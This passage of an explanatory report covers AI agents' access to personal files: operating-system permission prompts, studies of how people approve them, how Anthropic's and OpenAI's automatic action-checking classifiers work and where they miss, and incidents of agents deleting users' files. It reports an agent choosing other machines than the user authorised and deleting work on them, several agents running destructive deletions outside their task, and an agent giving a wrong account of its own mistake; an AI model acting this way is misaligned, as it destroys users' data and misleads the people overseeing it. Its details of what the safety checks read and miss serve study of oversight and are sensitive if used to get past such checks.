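The separate OK buttons might well have helped Aten, if he did grant access without realising what it covered. But the changes apply only to new requests, so anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September keeps that setting without going through the new steps. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) describes a menu bar list of apps that have the permission, which could remind these users that they granted it.

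Tsai's main objection to the October announcement was that a frightening warning doesn't protect someone who has a good reason to continue. A person who installs Muse probably wants it to find things in their mail. If they can only choose between everything and nothing, the warning mostly shifts the blame from Apple to them. "Choose Folders" addresses part of this objection, but in the November version an app still couldn't specify to macOS which folders it needed. The app had to display its own instructions and the user had to find the folders, which took even more steps than before. Apple told users to contact the app's developer if they were unsure which folders to choose.

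The third test version, in early December, seems to fix that with Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could access (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*; AppleInsider, 2026, *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk*). People can learn something about their own Mac from a figure like 20,000 emails that they can't learn from a general warning. Studies of how people answer prompts would need to test whether they read carefully enough to notice the figure.

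Tsai had also asked for a read-only option, so that an app could search his data without being able to damage it, but the November version didn't have one. This may be the most useful feature still missing for file agents, since a request like "find my tax documents" only requires reading.

Apple's own assistant doesn't go through any of this. Viticci is sympathetic to the complaint that Siri has similar access to the user's data but doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer notes that users of macOS 27 have to exclude the apps they don't want Siri or Apple Intelligence to use. Heer doesn't believe that protecting Siri was Apple's motive, and neither writer shows that it was. Still, users see several red buttons for Muse and none for Siri, partly because Apple makes both Siri and the operating system.

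As of early December 2026, all these changes were in test versions. Most Mac users still had the old switch.

### "Find my tax documents" on both systems

Suppose a user has 12,800 files, 12 of which are tax documents. Documents holds 3,000 files, including seven of the tax documents. Downloads holds 500, including two, and Desktop holds 60, including one. The last two tax documents are among 40 files in Taxes, a folder the user created next to Documents. The remaining files are in Pictures (8,000), Music (1,000) and Videos (200), which is called Movies on a Mac. The agent's app is new, so the user hasn't answered any prompts for it yet, and none of the folders sync to the cloud.

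The table includes only the operating system's prompts. The Windows rows apply to a preview build with the workspace turned on and leave out public folders.

| System and choice | Prompts during the task | Files the agent can read | Tax documents among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, ask every time | At least 1 | 12,760 | 10 |
| Windows, allow always | 0 | 12,760 | 10 |
| Windows, never allow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
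| macOS, all three prompts refused | 3 | 9,240 | 2 |
| macOS, all three prompts allowed | 3 | 12,800 | 12 |
| macOS, Full Disk Access already on | 0 | 12,800, plus Mail and Messages | 12 |

On Windows, a single approval gives the agent access to all six known folders, although three of them contain no tax documents. The agent can also change every file it can read, which the request doesn't require. It misses the two documents in the Taxes folder because that folder is in the user's profile directory but isn't a known folder.

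On a Mac, the user gets separate prompts for Desktop, Documents and Downloads, and can refuse any of them. This gives the user finer control, but the default access is looser. The agent can probably read Taxes, Pictures, Music and Movies without a prompt, provided the pictures are ordinary files and not part of the Photos app's library. A user who refuses all three prompts may think they have blocked the agent from reading their files, but it can still read 9,240 of them.

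The AI app's own access limits can reduce these numbers or add more prompts. If the user has connected only Documents to Claude, Claude can reach 3,000 files and seven of the tax documents, even if the operating system would allow more. If Claude asks for the other folders, the user may have to answer prompts from both Claude and macOS for the same folder. ChatGPT's local agent can by default read almost anywhere the system permits, so on a Mac the table is a fair guide to what it can reach.

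A refusal can also cause trouble later, because macOS stores the answer and doesn't show the prompt again. Suppose the user declines the prompt for Downloads because they are busy, and the agent returns ten documents. When they repeat the request the next year, the agent still can't open the folder. Unless it reports the failure, the user gets an incomplete set of documents with no sign that anything is missing, and has to remember the earlier refusal to know which setting to change.

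## Asking the user or checking automatically: what the evidence shows

A permission prompt protects files only if the user reads it and refuses when they should, while an automatic check depends on the reviewing model recognising what the user would have refused. Researchers studied how people answer permission prompts on phones long before agents existed. The evidence on agents is newer and more limited, and Anthropic published the largest direct comparison of people with an automatic check while making that check a default.

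### Phone permissions

In 2012, Android showed users a list of permissions whenever they installed an app, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during a given installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The questions were hard, and the researchers themselves discovered only later that any Android app could open the photo library without permission, which changed the right answer to one of them.

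A minority did read the list, and about 20% of the laboratory group knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hoped that they could warn others in app reviews. Such warnings don't help with an agent's prompt, which appears once, to one person, about that person's files.

Phones later began asking users for permission when an app requested the data. To estimate how many prompts this could produce, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million permission requests. Three quarters came when the user had no sign that the app was running. Apps requested the most sensitive data, such as location and text messages, 213 times an hour per person, far too often to prompt each time. When participants saw screenshots from their own week, they said they would have blocked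 35% of the requests. In about half of those cases, they didn't think the app needed the data to function.

In 2017, the same group tried to predict people's answers in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues collected 4,224 answers from 131 people, whose phones asked about at most one recent permission request a day. Asking once per app and type of data, then reusing the answer, matched what people wanted 84% of the time. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) reached 96.8% by learning from earlier answers and asking only when its confidence was low.

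53% of the participants nearly always allowed or nearly always denied requests, so they were easy to predict. For the other 47%, whose answers varied with the situation, asking once correctly predicted their choice only about 64% of the time.

### What carries over to agents

The findings on attention probably carry over to agents, since people also answer an agent's prompts while doing something else. The finding that people judge a request by whether it fits the task probably carries over too. An agent's user may even be better placed to judge this because they have just typed the task, whereas a phone owner may not know that a weather app is checking their location.

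The prediction method carries over less well to agents. The phone classifier dealt with ten types of permission, and the same apps asked for the same data repeatedly. An agent can write an entirely new command, so a user's approval of one script is weak evidence of whether they would approve the next. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tried to apply the method to agents by asking people about imagined requests to a future assistant. But it first asked participants about their privacy concerns, which may have made them more cautious than someone who wants a job finished. The 2015 phone study avoided questioning people during the week for that reason.

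Agents' prompts are also harder to read than a permission request like "Read your text messages". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. People mostly write reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't measure how often prompts work.

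### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 97%. A high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. OpenAI's automatic check, which isn't subject to fatigue from repeated prompts, approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it, according to company figures reported by Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*.

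A more suggestive figure in Anthropic's August article is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans appear less often than command prompts, and people can read them as ordinary text. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This works for a programmer who follows the work on screen, but not for someone who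 asks an agent to sort a folder and then leaves.

Growing trust may not explain all of the rise. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, and Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some people may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

Many people had already stopped at least some of the prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used permission-bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. An automatic check therefore often adds review where there was none.

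### Do people catch the dangerous action?

Anthropic compared asking the user with checking automatically. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the check had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

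The drop from 17% to 5% is the best evidence so far that an agent's prompts wear people down. The 13.6% is harder to apply to home users. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and someone who sees a command that would delete their wedding photos may look more carefully. However, the people in Felt's laboratory were installing apps on their own phones, and most of them didn't look. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and a check should do best on commands like that.

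An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), came closer to consumer use. In it, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the task, including reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

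| How permission worked | People | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 on average | about 40% |

In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action stopped far more unwanted ones than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts explained in plain language what the assistant would do and named the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't asked for. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the gap suggests that people do much better with a few readable prompts than with a long run of commands.

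Yan used a strict standard, counting every approval outside the task as a failure. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it to. It is harder to argue that the 35% who approved the permanent deletion wanted that.

In the group with the model, the model flagged all seven out-of-task actions, along with three actions that the task needed. Automatically blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all ten. Asking users instead avoided the three false blocks, but users approved 46% of the out-of-task actions.

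The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. In this group, 148 out-of-task actions went ahead, 133 of them because the user had approved a prompt.

### What the automatic check reads

In March, Anthropic described how Claude Code's check works. Tools that only read or search skip it. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because programmers can inspect them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project go to a classifier.

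The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where someone may have planted instructions. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for such instructions and adds a warning when it finds any.

Most actions get only a quick yes or no from the classifier, which leans towards blocking at this stage. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. It applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending private data out, weakening security, and changing what belongs to other people. It also decides whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. "Clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a software project) doesn't permit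 a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act.

The agent receives the reason for any block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version as a separate agent that takes over decisions at the edge of the sandbox. This reviewer sees a shortened transcript that includes some of what the original agent has read, and it can look things up itself with read-only access. According to OpenAI, the user is still prompted to decide which apps the original agent may control through the screen.

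### How often the check is wrong

A check can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one. Anthropic's March results show how its two stages trade one error for the other:

| Test | Actions | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent overstepped | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
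| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure matters most for everyday use because it comes from real overstepping, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

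Anthropic wrote in March that the automatic check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it reported that the check matched or beat manual review on every measure. The check had improved by then, but the August comparison was also with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a much lower standard than careful review.

In the August results, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

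In the other test, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the check on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average with the check off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. OpenAI's check had a larger effect in the same evaluation, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, although OpenAI had released a newer version by the time the results appeared. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

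### When the request is unclear

Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the check might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. An independent test in November 2026 suggests that this weakness is large. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three products on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The tasks came from an earlier stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), and were written to leave the limits of the request unclear.

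| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checks blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. This is weak evidence of how well they judge actions in general, because for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague.

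More capable models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's check a stronger model, it missed just one of 24 actions, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

The checks worked much better with one added sentence saying whose files and which project the request covered. They missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked 2% to 3%. The sentence helped the agents even more, and none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. However, the researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A user who forgets the colleague's files when typing the request may also forget them when adding a limit.

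A check can recognise a command that sends passwords to a stranger from the command alone, because it is dangerous whatever the user typed. The 89% in Anthropic's experiment comes from clearly dangerous commands, but much of the harm a file assistant can do in a home folder depends on what the user meant. For example, deleting a folder of old letters is harmful if the user meant to keep them.

### A worked comparison

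All the rates in this example are invented. An agent takes 200 actions, two of them harmful. If the user must approve each action and stops 30% of the harmful ones, 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 harmful actions go through on average. An automatic check that misses 15% of harmful actions lets 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 through. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 198 harmless actions, it raises about two false alarms. In this example, the check is safer and replaces 200 interruptions with about two.

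Now suppose the harmful actions come from a misread request, such as the agent taking "clean up" to include deleting old letters. The automatic check has only the same words to interpret, so assume it stops 20% of these actions. The user knows what they meant, so assume they stop 60%.

| The two harmful actions | Get past the user | Get past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Both obviously dangerous | 1.4 | 0.3 |
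| One obviously dangerous, one misreading | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Both misreadings | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If q is the share of harmful actions that come from misreadings, the user lets through 1.4 − 0.6q and the automatic check lets through 0.3 + 1.3q. The automatic check lets fewer through when q is below about 58%.

The 60% is a generous estimate for someone who has already answered a hundred prompts. If tiredness lowers it to 30%, the user lets 1.4 harmful actions through regardless of cause, and the automatic check does better as long as misreadings make up less than about 85% of the harmful actions. The choice therefore depends on what is likely to harm a person's files, which none of these studies measured for home users.

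### Who makes the judgement

Prompts leave the decision to the only person who knows what the request meant. The usual objection is that they train people to click through them, and both the phone studies and Anthropic's experiment support this well. The objection is strongest against frequent prompts full of commands, like those Claude Code's users were getting, and weaker against a few clear questions.

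An automatic check also hides decisions from the user. Someone who clicks "allow" at least knows there was a decision to make, but an action that the check approves runs without a prompt. Users can look up some of the rules, since OpenAI's *Auto-review* links to the full policy in a public code repository and Claude Code has a command that prints the default rules. Programmers may read them, but someone who wants a tidy Downloads folder almost certainly won't.

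The company also decides how much risk to accept for fewer interruptions. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more missed actions to get far fewer wrong blocks. That may well be the right balance, since people tend to switch protection off when false alarms are constant. But the company benefits when its agent works without stopping. In the same August article, it reported that business customers using the check ship about 25% more code changes. The company's interest in the outcome is a good reason to want outside tests like those by Yan and by Yang and colleagues, which had less favorable results.

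### Asking only about what can't be undone

A product can prompt the user only before irreversible actions and let the rest run, with or without an automatic check. Cowork follows this approach by prompting before permanent deletion. The 2015 phone study aimed to spare people requests that were expected, reversible or of no concern to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action can be undone as well as whether it is allowed.

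In the invented example, suppose that ten of the 200 actions are irreversible, including both harmful misreadings. The user now answers ten prompts instead of 200. If they still stop 60% of the misreadings, 0.8 harmful actions get through, as before, but the user is much more likely to stay alert enough to achieve that 60%.

It is hard to decide what belongs among the ten. Overwriting a file belongs there, as does deleting one. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that a disclosed location cannot be made private again, and the same is true of a medical letter once an agent has sent its contents to a company's servers. A prompt for every file the agent reads would bring back the 200 interruptions, so it is better to protect private files by keeping them in a folder the agent cannot access.

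An automatic check can also approve actions outside the user's request because they are reversible. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, Codex's check rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Such an approval is tolerable when a file is moved to the wrong folder, provided the user finds out and can move it back.

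Developers can reduce how often an agent needs to ask by making more of its actions reversible, for example by having it move files to the Trash and keep a copy before overwriting. This also protects people who say yes by mistake. In Yan's study, 45 of 113 people approved a permanent deletion they had never requested, and some of them may have done so by mistake.

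## When the agent misread the scope and files were lost

Yan's study used a simulated deletion, but users of Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity have lost real files, including 15 years of family photos, most of a home folder and everything on a drive. These three accounts come mainly from the people who lost the files, though OpenAI later confirmed that its model had deleted some users' files by mistake.

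### Fifteen years of family photos

Early in 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop. Claude asked for permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, and Davidov agreed. The request sounded routine because Word and Excel create small hidden files next to open documents and sometimes leave them behind. Claude then deleted a folder named "photos", which held his wife's pictures of their children, friends' weddings and travel.

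Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude admitted the mistake: its script had run "rm -rf" on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". That command deletes everything inside a folder without asking for confirmation.

Claude doesn't seem to have taken "organize" as permission to delete photos, and hardly anyone would, though the word is vague. It was trying to delete an empty folder but deleted a full one by mistake. Folder permissions couldn't prevent this, because Davidov had to connect the folder he wanted organised. Cowork's commands could reach only connected folders, so the photos were presumably in one.

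Asking for his approval didn't protect the files because the question described different ones. It isn't clear whether he was answering a prompt from the app or a question Claude wrote. If Cowork already required permission for every permanent deletion, as it does now, either the prompt described the wrong files or the script ran without a prompt.

The photos weren't in the Trash, and NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that recovery software failed too. Apple support then told Davidov about an iCloud feature that restores deleted files, and it brought the photos back. Landymore quotes no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic's safety guide makes the user responsible for any data Claude modifies. That is hard on Davidov's wife, because the photos were hers but he gave the approval.

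### Most of a Mac's home folder

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the startup founder Matt Shumer gave its Sol model a clean-up task in Codex. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work got the location of a folder wrong and ran "rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox", which deletes Shumer's home folder. He stopped it after it had removed most of his files. The record does not mention any files being recovered.

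Codex didn't ask Shumer first. He acknowledged using full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The case helped put TechFinitive's reviewer off that mode.

Six days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the error in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model tried to redirect $HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

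The statement doesn't give every step, but one likely sequence begins with the agent setting $HOME to a temporary folder so that a program it is testing won't touch the user's real settings. After the test, the agent deletes $HOME to clean up. If that deletion runs in a new command session, the earlier change no longer applies, and $HOME refers to the real home folder again.

OpenAI said that this shouldn't happen even in full access. It promised to revise the model's standing instructions, guide users towards safer modes and add safeguards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Revising the instructions looks like a partial reversal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models got extra cautionary instructions about overwriting data, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

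By August, Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had removed one way that full access could be turned on unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder. If that summary is right, some of the people who lost files may never have chosen full access, the mode OpenAI blamed.

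### A drive instead of a cache

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was using Google's programming tool Antigravity to build an app for rating and sorting photos, according to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025). On 27 November 2025 he wanted to clear the project's cache, a store of disposable data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, Antigravity ran "rmdir /s /q d:\", a command that removes everything on the D: drive.

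Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking. Slashdot quotes the agent as writing afterwards, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." Tassos had asked it only to delete the cache, but by using Turbo mode he had permitted every command in advance. He accepted part of the blame and blamed Google for the rest, saying the design had no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

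Tassos ran the recovery program Recuva, but it couldn't restore his images or videos, according to Fudzilla. He also posted an 11-minute video of the damage, which is more evidence than most such reports include. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating. On 21 July 2026, a user of Google's forum described a similar loss of a C: drive in *CRITICAL BUG*.

### Wrong paths and misread requests

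In all three cases the agent was trying to remove something it had classed as disposable, but its command named a different location. Other reports describe the same error. Willison (2025) quotes a Claude Code command that listed three project folders for deletion and then "~/", shorthand for the home folder. Docker describes a case where Claude Code created a folder literally named "~" and later tried to remove it with "rm -rf ~". Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a developer lost a 700 GB home folder through a clash between variables while testing safeguards against deletion.

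OpenAI's system card describes an incident in which Sol misread the scope of a request. A user authorised it to delete three remote virtual machines, 1, 2 and 3. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking and deleted working files on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Sol's commands ran on the machines it intended, but it had changed which machines it took the request to cover.

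An automatic check should catch an obviously dangerous command like "rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox", and Sottiaux says OpenAI's check rejects such actions. The misreading is harder to catch, because a command that deletes machine 5 looks just like one that deletes machine 1.

A folder grant also works against some of these errors and not others:

| Loss | Question to the user | Main failure | Would access to only the intended folder have prevented it? |
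|---|---|---|---|
| Family photos, Cowork | About temporary Office files | Wrong folder, and a question that didn't describe the loss | Probably not |
| Home folder, Codex | None | Wrong path, with full access | Yes |
| D: drive, Antigravity | None | Wrong path, with commands running unchecked | Yes |
| Virtual machines, Codex | None about the substitutes | Misread scope | Only if access covered just the named machines |

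For the two losses marked "Yes", it doesn't matter why the path was wrong, because a sandbox blocks any deletion outside the workspace. But the boundary has to be a technical one, because naming a folder in a message tells the model what the user wants without stopping a command from reaching other folders. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that they told Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder, and that it began deleting files across the C: drive and they lost 700 GB.

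The workspace boundary doesn't protect files inside the workspace. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a Codex clean-up that should have removed one small temporary folder but apparently emptied the whole workspace. The command went through two Windows command programs in turn, and the user suspects that the folder's name got lost between them, so that the deletion applied to the current folder instead.

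Another post in the C: drive thread is harder to explain. Everything in a Mac's Documents folder disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day its owner first used the Codex app. The task was to fill in an Excel template. The app was set to ask for approval, and the sandbox limited changes to a Codex folder inside Documents. The log shows no command that deleted or moved Documents. It is unclear from the post whether the log is incomplete and the sandbox failed, or something else emptied the folder.

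### How often this happens

Reports like these show that agents can lose files this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because someone who restores a folder from a backup has less reason to post about it than someone with a dramatic loss. Counting entries in the AI Incident Database wouldn't give a rate either, since the database groups similar cases under the first one reported.

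OpenAI has said only that there were "a handful of reports" of the July deletions and that they happened "extremely rarely". It didn't publish the number of tasks. A handful is a tiny share of the millions of people who used Codex each week by then, but the mistake mostly occurred when the new model was running in full access, and most users probably weren't running it that way. The rate among those who were could be much higher.

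The closest thing to a measurement is in the system card. OpenAI placed user changes and data in the work area and tested whether each model could finish its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, Sol 0.83, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models 0.81 and 0.73. If the score is the share of tasks in which the data survived, Sol overwrote something in about one task in six. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke this error, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower. OpenAI also found that Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did, though it describes the absolute rates as low. None of these figures covers someone using an agent to tidy a home folder.

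### Why a deletion command skips the Trash

When a user drags a file to the Trash on a Mac or deletes it in File Explorer on Windows, the system moves the file to a special folder, where it stays until the user empties the Trash or Recycle Bin.

Commands such as "rm" and "rmdir" don't use the trash folder. They tell the file system to remove the file's entry and mark its space as free. This suits the programs that normally run them, which may create and delete thousands of temporary files that would fill the disk if kept. When an agent uses these commands, personal photos skip the trash folder just as temporary files do.

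Antigravity wrongly told Tassos that the files had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of the "/q" in the command. "/q" only turns off the confirmation prompt, and "rmdir" bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without it. An agent's account of its mistake is generated text like any other, so it needs to be checked against the log.

Recovery software looks for file contents that remain in the freed space. It often fails on modern solid-state drives because the operating system reports freed space to the drive, which may erase it soon afterwards. Stopping the agent quickly doesn't help much either. In a case reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted an average of about 466 files a second. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,600.

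### Backups, synced folders and copies

Requiring permission can prevent a mistake only if someone recognises it in time, but a reversible action can be undone even if the user, the model and the automatic check all miss the mistake.

A snapshot or backup preserves files as they were at one moment, so restoring it can undo deletions, overwriting and bad moves, but loses any work done since. According to eWeek, the developer Joey Kudish also reported that Sol had deleted files it shouldn't have, and that backups let him recover. But an agent with full access can change or delete a backup on a connected drive, so at least one copy should be somewhere the agent can't write.

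Version history keeps earlier states of individual files. It is the best protection against a bad edit, but it exists only where an app or storage service provides it.

Cloud sync can spread a deletion from one computer to all of a user's devices, but it can also make the files recoverable. In Davidov's case, iCloud had already copied the change and there was no Time Machine backup, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. The files were permanently deleted from the Mac but could still be recovered from the cloud, because Apple keeps deleted iCloud Drive files for 30 days, even if the user deleted them on another device, according to its *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*.

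Davidov knew about the loss because Claude told him. People rarely open 15-year-old photos, so if the agent had reported only that the desktop was now organised, the 30 days could easily have passed before he noticed.

An agent can also work on a copy and leave the originals unchanged until the user accepts the result. Cowork's move to the cloud in October partly does this, because a script with the same mistake should now delete Claude's copies and not the photos on the user's computer. Changes that Claude sends back through the desktop app still affect the originals.

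Copies also create a risk, because the agent has to clean them up. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Since so many losses begin with an agent deleting its own temporary files, it would be safer for the app to provide a separate scratch folder and empty it when the task ends. The agent would then rarely need a deletion command.

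### What a deletion prompt covers

Requiring approval for permanent deletion, as Cowork does, is worth the interruption because it would have given Shumer and Tassos a chance to refuse. But the requirement protects files only if the app recognises the deletion and the prompt describes it correctly.

The app can easily recognize a deletion when the agent uses the app's own deletion tool. This is harder with a script, which can delete files in many ways and may determine their locations only as it runs. If a prompt gives only the script's name, the user can't tell from it that any photos are at risk.

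A prompt that names only a folder isn't much better. "Delete the folder photos?" might have alarmed Davidov, but nobody would be alarmed by "Delete the folder temp2?", whatever was inside. Just before the deletion, the app should look up the exact location and show the number and kinds of files, their total size and whether the user can get them back. A distracted person can answer "Permanently delete 15,000 pictures, the oldest from 2011?" The app has to get the numbers from the disk, not the model, because Claude would have described an empty folder.

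Claude's script could have avoided that mistake without a prompt by using the ordinary "rmdir" command instead of "rm -rf". On a Mac, "rmdir" removes a folder only if it is empty, so the command would have failed and the photos would have survived.

Moving all deleted files to the Trash by default would protect more files than a prompt would, and the app could ask for confirmation only before emptying the Trash. The main drawbacks are that the files keep taking up disk space and that permanently deleting a private file takes an extra step.

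Neither measure covers changes that don't count as deletion, such as overwriting a contract or renaming 5,000 photos. Renaming leaves the pictures intact, but it can break a catalogue that finds them by name, and it discards anything the old names recorded, such as who was in each picture.

Moving files can destroy them too. Suppose three folders from the same camera each contain 500 pictures, numbered IMG_0001 to IMG_0500, and the user asks for them all in one folder. The Mac's "mv" command normally overwrites a file of the same name without a prompt, so a script that simply moves each folder's contents in turn would leave only 500 of the 1,500 pictures. The agent would never have run a deletion command, so a rule that prompts the user only before deletions would not prevent the loss. To guard against this, the app has to check for name clashes before each move or take a snapshot before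 the task begins.

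## What the user can see during and after the work

A user can restore 1,000 overwritten pictures from a backup only if they notice that the pictures are gone. An app's design determines what users can see, but it can't make them notice it. Product guides show what users could learn before, during and after a task, though only studies of users can show how much of this they take in.

### Before, during and after a task

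The table draws on user guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, including OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, which explains how to remove permissions. "Aim" marks something that Microsoft says agents or Windows should do but does not describe as a working feature. The other Windows entries describe a preview.

| What the user can learn or do | Claude | ChatGPT Work | Windows agents |
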